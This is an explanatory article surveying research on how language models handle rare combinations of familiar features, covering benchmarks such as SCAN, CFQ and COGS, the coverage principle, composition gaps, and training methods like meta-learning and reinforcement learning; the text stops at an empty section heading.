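# How Language Models Handle Rare Combinations of Familiar Features

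## What counts as a rare combination of known features

Compositional generalisation is a learning system's ability to handle new combinations of parts that it learned separately. Suppose a language model's training text mentions black dogs and white cats but never a black cat. If the model answers questions about a black cat as well as it does about the other animals, it has generalised compositionally. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Adversarial Concept Search* and treat the ability as crucial for reliable performance on inputs that differ from the training data. The example is simplified, since real training text often mentions black cats.

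A feature is a property of a request that can vary independently of the others, such as its topic, language, wording, length or number of constraints. Each feature takes one of several values, and a combination is a choice of one value for each. A rare combination is one that has a sensible answer and whose values are each common in the training data but seldom or never occur there together. For example, a request for a limerick in Portuguese about crop insurance combines a common form, language and topic that hardly anyone has put together. Researchers also use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. The two kinds of feature need not match one to one. Lu and colleagues point out that Spanish may correspond to a whole set of internal directions.

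*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "combinatorial generalisation", and that some use the term interchangeably with "compositional generalisation". The paper distinguishes new combinations of features on the same objects, such as a black cat, from new sets of objects and relations, such as a stack of three blocks after training on stacks of two. Much of the evidence on language models comes from chained questions, where the answer to one part is used in the next, and these don't fit either category exactly.

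### Systematicity

The philosophical ancestor of the idea is systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called a capacity systematic when the ability to understand some sentences is bound up with the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the line for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like that: nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". (Vocabulary really is like a phrase book. Knowing the word "cat" is no help with "deciduous conifer".)

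Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from this that sentences have structure. If sentences consist of parts that fill roles according to rules, anyone who knows the parts and the rules can understand both sentences about John. If each sentence were a single unit with no parts, it would be a mystery why people who understand one also understand the other. They argued that thought shows the same pattern, so mental representations must have parts too. They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections strengthen and weaken with experience. Such networks learn from how often things occur together, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in that process explains why having one ability should bring the other with it.

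Today's language models descend from those networks, but the argument's premise is in doubt for them, so we have to test whether they are systematic. Inferring structure from behaviour is also less secure than it looks. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) looked inside models that had correctly answered two-step questions. When a model gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the paper usually found a trace of the opposite itself on the way to the answer. When a model gave the birth year of a film's director, the paper found no trace of the director. Across tasks, the presence of such a trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

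Productivity and compositionality are easy to confuse with systematicity. Productivity is the capacity to form an unlimited number of sentences from finite means. Critics could dispute that people have this capacity, because no one ever produces more than a finite number. Compositionality, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, is the principle that a word makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it appears. Idioms are exceptions, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help a reader understand "kicked the bucket". A fair test uses parts that keep their meaning when joined, because a model that misreads an unfamiliar idiom is missing a piece of vocabulary rather than failing to combine familiar parts.

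### Three ways the mix of inputs can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs a model was trained on and the mix it receives in use. The example below uses 100 training sentences about animals and 100 later questions from users. Each cell shows the number of training sentences before the arrow and the number of questions after it.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
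| **Dog** | 50 → 25 | 0 → 25 | 50 → 50 |
| **Cat** | 0 → 25 | 50 → 25 | 50 → 50 |
| **Total** | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 100 → 100 |

Dogs, cats, black and white are each as frequent as before, so the table's row and column totals stay the same. Only the cells inside, which count each combination, change. Rare combinations involve only this kind of shift. If users had asked about ginger cats, the table would need a column for a color that was absent from training, which is a new feature value. If they had asked 80 questions about black dogs and 20 about white cats, the totals would have changed, but every dog would still be black and every cat white.

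*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) explains why shifts can be divided into new values, changed frequencies and changed correlations. The frequency of two features occurring together is the frequency of the first multiplied by the frequency of the second given the first. For example, the frequency of black cats in a set of animals is the frequency of black animals multiplied by the share of black animals that are cats. New values and changed frequencies of colour alter the first term, and a changed correlation alters the second, so together they account for any shift in the pair. The division also matters in practice. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 image models to compare 19 methods of making them robust, and found that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

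The table is simpler than ordinary text, which also contains black coats and white walls. These give a model some chance of learning "black" separately from "dog". By contrast, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A learner can sort these shapes by colour alone and make no mistakes. Colour then becomes a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training only because it happens to occur with the real cause.

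*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for building tests based on the joint-frequency shift. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same atoms into new compounds. A good test keeps atom frequencies as similar as possible between the training and test sets while making compound frequencies as different as possible.

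To measure the difference, they take each item's share in training to the power α and its share in the test to the power 1 − α, multiply the two, add up the products over all items and subtract the sum from one:

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes a small but nonzero share count for almost as much as a large one. Without a weighting step that prevents double counting, the divergence in the animal table is 0 for single words and 0.46 for pairs. If every hundred training sentences instead include one black cat, one white dog, 49 black dogs and 49 white cats, the divergence for pairs drops to 0.10.

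So on this measure, the difference between never and seldom matters much more than the difference between seldom and often. Keysers and colleagues chose the exponent by intuition, and whether a few examples help a model that much needs to be tested. A pair may also be rare only because its members are rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) accounts for this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's actual frequency to the frequency expected by chance. If a black cat appears in one of a hundred sentences when chance would give 25, the ratio is 0.04. A pair of obscure words can appear far less often than that and still have a ratio of 1.

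Outsiders mostly do not know what the training sets of large models contain, and even a combination that never appeared in training may have the same effect as one that did. For example, if a word's most frequent letter is a vowel, picking out the vowels and then finding the most frequent letter gives the same result as finding the most frequent letter and then keeping it if it is a vowel. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences of such operations and tested them on sequences absent from training. Models that had learned from final answers alone appeared to generalise, but their performance fell to near zero once the test excluded sequences equivalent to a training sequence. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that "unseen" should mean a new relation between input and output, which a new order of known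 steps does not guarantee.

### Why most combinations must be rare

Eight features with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Each additional five-valued feature multiplies that total by five, which makes it harder to raise coverage, the share of possible combinations that the training data contains. Pairs of values are much easier to cover because there are only 700 of them (28 pairs of features, with 25 pairs of values each). A training set can therefore easily contain every pair and still miss most of the full combinations.

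Uneven frequencies make some combinations much rarer. Suppose each of eight independent features has one usual value that turns up 60% of the time and four others that turn up 10% of the time each. Although none of these values is rare, a given combination of eight less usual values turns up only once in 100 million requests, and there are 65,536 such combinations, about a sixth of the total. About 41% of requests would contain at least four less usual values, but no single combination of that sort would turn up more than about once in 77,000 requests. Rare combinations therefore matter as a group, even though almost any one of them could be ignored. The exact figures mean little, because real features are not independent and some combinations make no sense, but correlation between features makes some valid combinations even rarer.

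Laboratory studies work with much smaller spaces. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) states the general problem in terms of a set of concepts, each with several possible values, where a model must transfer from a subset of the combinations to all of them. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), ten digits in four colours on four backgrounds give 160 combinations. The image generator trained on 120 of them (75%) and was tested on the other 40. The same paper also uses face photographs, which are closer to ordinary data. Their 14 yes-or-no attributes allow 16,384 combinations, and the experiment used 74 that occur in the photographs.

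### The composition gap and its baseline

A model can fail a combined task because it fails one of the parts, so only a shortfall below the accuracy expected from the parts alone can count as a failure to combine them. Suppose a model gets one part right 95% of the time and the other 90%, and its errors on the two are independent. It should then get the whole task right 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. A score of 85% would be too close to this baseline to suggest a problem, but a score of 70% would leave a gap of 15.5 points that errors on the parts don't explain.

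Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) applied this baseline to school mathematics in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They chained pairs of word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They then subtracted the product of the accuracies on the two separate problems from the accuracy on the chained pair. Most of the models they tested scored below the baseline, and the smaller and cheaper models fell further below it.

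Errors on the two parts may not be independent. With parts at 95% and 90%, the model gets both right on 85% of items if its mistakes never coincide, and on 90% if they coincide as often as possible, so assuming independence makes little difference. With both parts at 70%, those limits are 40% and 70%, and the product, 49%, is a poor estimate. A direct count of the items on which the model gets both parts right is better. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this count for questions that need a commonsense choice and then one arithmetic step. For example, the model must work out how many tools on a list go in the cabinet for electrical items.

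| Accuracy (%) | Choice alone | Sum alone | Product | Both right | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Non-expert people | 84.4 | 89.4 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

For all 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues report in detail, the product of the accuracies on the two parts is within two percentage points of the measured share of questions with both parts right. Treating the parts as independent was therefore a good approximation here. The models' shortfall on whole questions is far too large to be explained by errors on the separate parts. People showed no shortfall, but that comparison is less exact because no one answered both a whole question and its parts.

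The composition gap is the share of combined tasks a model fails among those whose parts it gets right separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick use this measure and report that the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a gap of between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had a gap of 18%. Alazraki and colleagues instead subtract accuracy on the combined tasks from accuracy on the separate parts, which gives Llama 3.3 70B a gap of 16.7 points. As a share of the items with both parts right, that is at least 18.6%. Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

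*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition. It counts a mathematics problem only if the model solves each intermediate step separately but still fails the whole problem when given an outline of the steps and all their answers. Six models failed in this way on 33–48% of problems, or 24–37% after likely grading errors were removed. The 354 problems are not a fair sample, because Wang and colleagues kept only those on which one base model had already solved the steps and failed the whole problem. They also could not test the final step separately without giving away the answer, so some of the failures may come from a hard final step rather than from combining the steps.

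A model can do clearly worse on a combination than its performance on the parts would suggest, even when combining them isn't the cause. Hosseini and colleagues found that several models did worse on the first problem in a chain just because a second problem was in the same prompt, even though the first didn't depend on the second. A careful test therefore also checks each part with the extra text present.

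### Where the failures could come from

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well across a very large amount of text. They then post-train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of tasks, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Each stage has its own mix of features, so a combination can be common in one and missing from the other.

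Researchers offer three explanations for failures on rare combinations. The first is that training data covers too few combinations, and models generalize little beyond those it covers. The second is that combining features is a separate skill. Larger models and better training can improve it, but present training has not fully taught it. The third is that models rely on shortcuts they learn from correlated data.

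## The view that models reach only as far as their training combinations

The simplest explanation of failures on rare combinations is that a model never learns the parts as separate parts. It learns which stretches of input lead to which outputs, and it can handle a new request only when its training data have shown that the pieces of that request are interchangeable with pieces of requests it has already seen. Researchers who hold this view call the process pattern matching. They accept that it lets a model handle a vast number of new requests, because most common words appear in many of the same contexts in ordinary text. For rare combinations, though, the training data may have too few shared contexts to show that the pieces are interchangeable.

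### SCAN and the word "jump"

The modern evidence begins with SCAN, a toy language that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A small grammar generates its 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and led the field in machine translation at the time. They tried 180 variants and kept different commands out of training in each experiment.

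| Commands kept for the test | Accuracy of the best variant |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The near-perfect score on the random test fits the pattern-matching view, because the pieces of almost any held-out command also appear in many training commands. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got 93% of the rest right, though one trained on 1% got only about 5%. The test was also easier than it looks, because the 2% training set already contained every test command without "and" or "after", about eight times on average. The network therefore mostly had to join halves it knew.

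In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself and on every command for the other actions, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". They almost never produced the right actions for "jump twice", which a person who knows "jump", "run" and "run twice" would understand. The "turn left" test has the same design, but its training data gave more help because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". In the "jump" test, the jumping action appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself.

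Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the test might be unfair, since nothing in the training data indicated that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. They added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set, and accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had extracted a rule for "twice" should have needed very few examples. Even the successes did not look like rule-following. A network that had nearly mastered "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

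A small translation experiment had a similar result. After training that included a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective, an English–French network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy". It correctly translated all eight with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also co-wrote *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", rather than on a word that had appeared in training only in isolation. The networks generalised considerably better on these arrangements. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), *Rearranging the Familiar* still concluded that the networks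 had not learned to compose.

### Tests closer to ordinary language

SCAN's grammar has only 38 rules. Keysers and colleagues used 443 rules to build CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. They split the questions using compound divergence, their measure of how differently the training and test sets combine the same parts. They then trained three networks to turn each question into a formal database query. Two were transformers, the type behind today's language models. On a random split, all three scored 97–99%. On the splits with maximum compound divergence, the networks scored 15–19%, despite about 96,000 training questions. A typical error was leaving out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

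They also built splits at many levels in between, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, whereas differences in length accounted for only 11–22%. This is the best early evidence for the pattern-matching view because it ties the size of the failure to the size of the change in combinations, whereas a single failure like the one on "jump" could have some local cause.

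Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested which kinds of new combination are hardest for networks that translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training data had 21 deliberate gaps. Some gaps required the networks to handle a known word in a known role that it had not filled in training. "Hedgehog", for example, occurred only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other gaps involved new sentence structures. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occurred only as objects in training, and the test used them as subjects. Accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but averaged 16–35% across the gaps, and it was zero or close to zero wherever the structure was new. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. Giving the networks 100 examples of each word instead of one did help, but that remedy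 applies only to new uses of words.

Part of this failure may be due to the test. COGS counts an answer as correct only if the formula matches exactly, so a network could correctly identify who ate what and still score zero. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of how the formulas are written that strongly affect the scores.

All of these networks were also trained from scratch. They saw "jump" in only a handful of SCAN sentences, whereas a model trained on a large part of the internet has seen it in countless contexts. The pattern-matching view therefore predicts that large pretrained models will score much better on the same tests, so good scores would not be evidence against it.

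### Multiplication and the cost of joining known steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, examined this question in a large pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-3. The tasks were multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. They represented each calculation as a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and arrows from each result to those that depend on it. A problem's depth is the length of the longest path through its graph, and its width is the number of results that have to be held at once.

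They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, nearly all the problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it was trained on but did very badly on larger ones. When trained to write out every step, it was again near-perfect on familiar sizes and failed completely on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs. Continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help either.

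Wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a separate association without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues calculated in advance which parts of an answer could be predicted from a few input digits, and found that the models got those parts right. They concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen and combine the results, without learning the procedure.

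Accuracy may also decline on larger problems because small errors accumulate, as Dziri and colleagues stress. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step calculation correctly only 61% of the time, even if it has learned the procedure perfectly. In addition, a number longer than any in training is a new value of a feature rather than a new combination of known values, and the same is true of SCAN's long action sequences. The clearer evidence about combinations comes from "jump", from CFQ, and from the parts of COGS that do not involve deeper nesting.

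Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, measured how much training data models need to learn a task made of several steps. If a model reuses steps it has already learned, learning to combine them should take less data than learning all of them anew. They trained models with the architecture of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, from scratch on four tasks together with their component steps. In one task, the model receives a string such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql". It starts at "ab", jumps to the word that begins with the same letters, "ab4fq", and would next jump to a word beginning with "fq", but there is none. It must output only the right-hand neighbours of the words it visits, here "xy wv7ql".

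The model learned to copy, to copy in reverse and to follow such chains. It needed about a million examples to learn the combined task, roughly ten times as many as all the component tasks together. It needed about as many when it had no training on the components. In all four tasks, learning the combination took more examples than relearning every component.

This is strong evidence that these models did not reuse the parts efficiently, but it does not show a fixed limit, because the models did eventually learn the combinations after training on many examples. The number of examples needed also depended on the training method. A smaller model that received extra feedback on intermediate results learned the chain task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model without this feedback scored zero with the same number. Later training methods have reduced the number further, and the opposing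 view, that models can learn to combine, starts from this improvement.

### The coverage principle

Unlike these experiments, *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for predicting which new inputs a pattern matcher can handle, using only the training data. Suppose a theatre sets prices in two steps. The type of customer and the day together determine a price band, and the band and the type of show determine the price. The learner sees customers, days, shows and prices, but never the bands.

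| Customer | Day | Show | Price in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Friday | Film | £6 |
| Pensioner | Sunday | Film | £6 |
| Student | Friday | Play | £11 |
| Pensioner | Sunday | Play | (absent) |

"Student on Friday" and "pensioner on Sunday" both occur with a film at the same price. Chang and colleagues call two such fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the outputs agree in every context they share. With k = 1, the film is enough, so the learner can swap one fragment for the other in the third row and predict the missing price, £11. With k = 2, it would also need to see both fragments with a second event, such as a concert, at matching prices. If the pensioner's film had cost £8, the fragments would not be equivalent, and the learner couldn't infer the price of the play from the table.

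A learner can chain swaps together. Suppose a child on Monday pays the same as a pensioner on Sunday for a concert. The learner can then work out the child's price for a play by swapping in the pensioner and then the student, although the training data contain neither the child's price for a play nor the pensioner's. One can draw all possible inputs as points and connect any two that differ only by an equivalent fragment. The learner can reach any input that is connected to a training example, directly or through other inputs. Chang and colleagues call this set of inputs the coverage of the data, a different use of the word from the share of combinations that the data contain. According to their principle, a learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for its answer to any input outside the set.

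They tested the idea on small models with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, using tables of random symbols so that no other regularity could help. With 50 symbols, accuracy on inputs out of reach stayed at 1 in 50, no better than guessing. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because those inputs required at least one table entry that the training data never used, and no learner can deduce a missing entry in a random table.

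For inputs within reach, accuracy rose with k, the number of shared contexts, and inputs with little support lagged behind even after very long training. A single shared context can be a coincidence, since two unrelated fragments will agree by chance in one context out of 50. Fragments that led to the same hidden value had more similar representations inside the model when there was more evidence that they were equivalent. Chang and colleagues suggest that models likewise fail on rare combinations in real text because these combinations, though technically within reach, are supported by too little evidence for the model to use.

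#### How much data two steps need

A rough count shows where the data requirement comes from. Let each of the three inputs take n possible symbols, which gives n³ inputs, and let the training set be a random N of them. The n² possible opening pairs (customer and day) lead to only n hidden values, so each pair has about n partners with which it could be swapped. The chance that two partners both appear in training with a given third symbol is (N/n³)². Over all n third symbols, they therefore share about N²/n⁵ contexts. When this number is small, the chance of sharing k contexts is roughly its kth power. To connect all the partners, each pair needs at least about one supported swap, so n × (N²/n⁵)^k must be at least about 1. Solving for N gives

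N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The 2025 paper stated only that the requirement grows at least with the square of n. A revised version, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026), proves the exponent above, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 when one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as more shared contexts are required. The measured exponent was 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three. At 2.26, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by eight, so a pattern matcher needs many more combinations but a smaller share of the possible ones. With 50 symbols, it needed about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations whose separate steps appeared in the training data.

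Larger models did not need less training data. The exponent for two steps stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and it was 2.00 for Mamba, which has a different architecture. Training the models to write out the intermediate values lowered the exponent for three steps from 2.58 to 1.76. With this training, the exponent for five steps was also about 1.76, presumably because each written step is a short problem of its own.

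#### When one variable acts by two paths

If the theatre now adds a surcharge to plays on Sundays, the day affects the price both through the band and directly. A student on Friday and a pensioner on Sunday may be in the same band and pay the same for a film but different prices for a play. The learner can now safely swap only customers who come on the same day, so what it learns about a price band on Fridays doesn't help on Sundays. In a random table of 50 symbols, an opening pair can be swapped with about one other pair on average, instead of about 50.

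Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Models that had mastered the ordinary two-step task failed on this version even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations. Increasing model size to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal representations still grouped the fragments by hidden value and second symbol together, rather than by hidden value alone. Having the models write out the hidden value improved accuracy but didn't eliminate the problem. Planning tasks often have this structure, since an early choice can affect both the next state and the final outcome. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why language models perform poorly on them.

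The revision also narrows the claim by defining pattern matching as generalisation within reach of such swaps, and it names two other ways to generalise. A learner might notice a general property of an operation, such as that the order of two numbers does not matter in multiplication, or it might apply an operation learned in one step to another. Random tables exclude both by design, although ordinary language and mathematics offer many opportunities for them. Given this definition of pattern matching, the principle is nearly true by definition. It is still unclear how much of a real language model's behaviour is pattern matching in this sense, and the revision grants that modern models seem to go far beyond it.

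### When whole procedures are interchangeable

Chang and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied its inputs, while Pruthi and colleagues varied the task itself by testing models on new sequences of known operations. Models trained on final answers alone reached 70% accuracy when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. This dependence on equivalents was easy to miss. When Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy on the test meant to exclude equivalents was 84%, because many weaker equivalences remained.

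Models that learned to write out each intermediate result did much better. In one experiment, the operations were random letter-for-letter substitutions, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. On new sequences of two to six operations, models trained on final answers scored zero, while the step-by-step models remained nearly perfect. A strict version of the pattern-matching view, which requires a whole procedure to be interchangeable with a known one, cannot explain the step-by-step models' success, but a weaker version can, because each single step had occurred many times in training.

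Even step-by-step models depended on module coverage, which is how well the training data show each operation in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have in the test. For each position, Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_test log(p_test / p_train),

where each p is the share of sequences with a given operation in that position. If sorting comes first in 10% of training sequences and 90% of test sequences, and one other operation makes up the rest, D is 1.76 with natural logarithms. It is zero if the shares match and infinite if a test operation never held that position in training. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell for both kinds of model. A model could thus know how to sort, and know every other operation in the sequence, and still fail because sorting had moved to an unfamiliar place.

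Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, to predict the output of computer programs. With the same number of training examples, accuracy rose substantially when the examples included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when they did not. They do not attribute the entire difference to this equivalence, since real programs also vary in length, structure and the software libraries they use.

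### What the view predicts and what would refute it

If training data alone limits which combinations a model can handle, a larger model trained on the same text should fail on the same rare combinations. The evidence for this comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If models of increasing size were trained on the same data and the larger ones succeeded on combinations that the smaller ones had too little evidence to handle, that would count heavily against the view.

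The view also predicts that correcting a failure requires training on similar combinations. More examples of "jump" in longer commands should help with "jump", but practice at combining other things should not. If teaching a model to combine features in one domain also improved its combinations in another, with no new examples from the second, the result would be hard to reconcile with swaps alone.

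A model would refute this view most directly by succeeding, without written steps, on combinations whose overall relation between input and output is new, in a task where general properties and reused operations cannot help. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a fragment and what counts as a context, because a defender of the view could otherwise always find some level of detail at which the model had only swapped one familiar piece for another. They would also need to know everything the model had trained on, which rules out most commercial models unless the test uses invented words or operations. Another obstacle is that the formal definition of coverage applies only to fixed-length inputs with one-symbol answers, so it cannot yet be used to determine what is within a model's reach in SCAN, CFQ or COGS, let alone in ordinary conversation.

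## The view that scale and training can teach models to combine

The main alternative to the pattern-matching view is that combining is a separate skill, which a model can practise on some parts and then use on others. On this view, the networks that could not handle "jump twice" failed because their training never required the skill. The best evidence comes from experiments that train a model to combine parts and then test it on new combinations.

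### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023 Lake and Baroni, who had introduced SCAN, published a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. As Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Compositional-ARC* (2025), it trains a model on a long series of small invented languages:

1. Draw up a random grammar that gives meanings to invented words. "Dax" might mean a green circle, "zup" a red circle, and "fep" that the symbol before it appears three times.
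2. Show the model some study examples, such as "dax", "dax fep" and "zup" with their symbols, and ask for the symbols that match a new instruction, "zup fep".
3. Adjust the model's internal numbers to make the right answer, three red circles, more likely. The model must also reproduce the answers to the study examples.
4. Discard the grammar and start again with another, in which "dax" means something else.

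Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 grammars. Words such as "dax" changed meaning between grammars, so the model could improve only by inferring meanings from the study examples and combining them. After training, it interpreted new instructions in new grammars about as systematically as people did. The transformer had no special machinery for combining, so the training accounts for this result.

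Mondorf and colleagues applied the method to puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, for example, objects of a certain shape might move down a cell, objects of a certain colour flip over, and objects that share the grid with a particular neighbour grow by a row. The model gets six examples in which one rule applies and six in which two apply. It must then produce the result when all three apply to the same object. The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, and the final combinations of three transformations in the test puzzles never occurred as final combinations in training. In an easier version, three examples show the full combination.

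| Grids exactly right (%) | Examples show all three rules together | Examples show one or two rules at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 64.04 | 0.53 |
| Minitron 8B, trained on similar puzzles | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| Minitron 8B, after extra training on each test's examples | not tested | 78.20 |
| Small model with meta-learning | 99.92 | 78.26 |

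The small model has 5.7 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than Minitron. It had trained on 82,908 puzzles of exactly this kind and can do nothing else, so its lead over the general-purpose models is less impressive than it looks. The Minitron rows are more informative. Minitron, which took first place in the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest on grid puzzles, almost never produced the three-rule combination from its parts. A little further training on the study examples of the test puzzles, which show only one or two rules at a time, raised its score to 78.20%. So the model was already big enough but lacked training on how the rules in front of it fit together.

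The small model needed the two-rule examples in its training. It got 86.7% of the test puzzles right, averaged over four ways of dividing the puzzles into training and test sets. Without the two-rule examples its score fell to 21.0%, but without the one-rule examples it fell only to 75.3%. So it had learned to extend pairs of rules to triples, but could rarely build a triple from single rules.

### Reinforcement learning on composed tasks

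Reinforcement learning is another way to give a model practice at combining familiar features, without showing it how. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether this is enough. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for instance by deleting repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16" so that the pretraining data could not reveal what they did. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on each function separately, by having it imitate correct worked answers. They then split the functions into two groups and used reinforcement learning on pairs from the first group, where the output of one function becomes the input of the next. Finally, they tested the model on combinations of functions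 from the second group, which it had been trained on only separately.

After this training, the model solved 64% of the held-out pairs. Its accuracy on three functions in a row rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although it had never been trained on more than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs was no better, giving 15% accuracy on pairs and at most 2.6% on three functions.

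A composition gap remains after practice on pairs. With practice on single functions alone, the model got about 90% of them right, and at that rate it should get three in a row right 73% of the time. Before the practice on pairs, over half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, no answers ignored the combination, and the most common error, at 55%, was misapplying a single function. Some functions may be harder to apply to the odd strings that other functions produce.

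Yuan and colleagues also tested whether training on string functions helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic moves of Countdown by imitation solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Extra reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model trained on string functions but not on Countdown failed completely.

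This kind of result is the hardest for the pattern-matching view to explain, since string functions and sums have no obvious pieces to swap. But it doesn't prove that there is one general skill of combining. The practice on strings may have taught something looser, such as a habit of working through every part of a question before answering. The gain was also limited to small puzzles, and the best model solved only about 6% of those with four numbers.

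Results on problems with five functions count against the sceptics' claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The test gives the models many attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the sceptics are right, the trained model's lead over the model before training should shrink as the attempts increase. It did shrink on one or two functions, but on five it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a transformer whose pretraining data are fully known. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before that training even with far more attempts.

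#### Practice on parts is not enough

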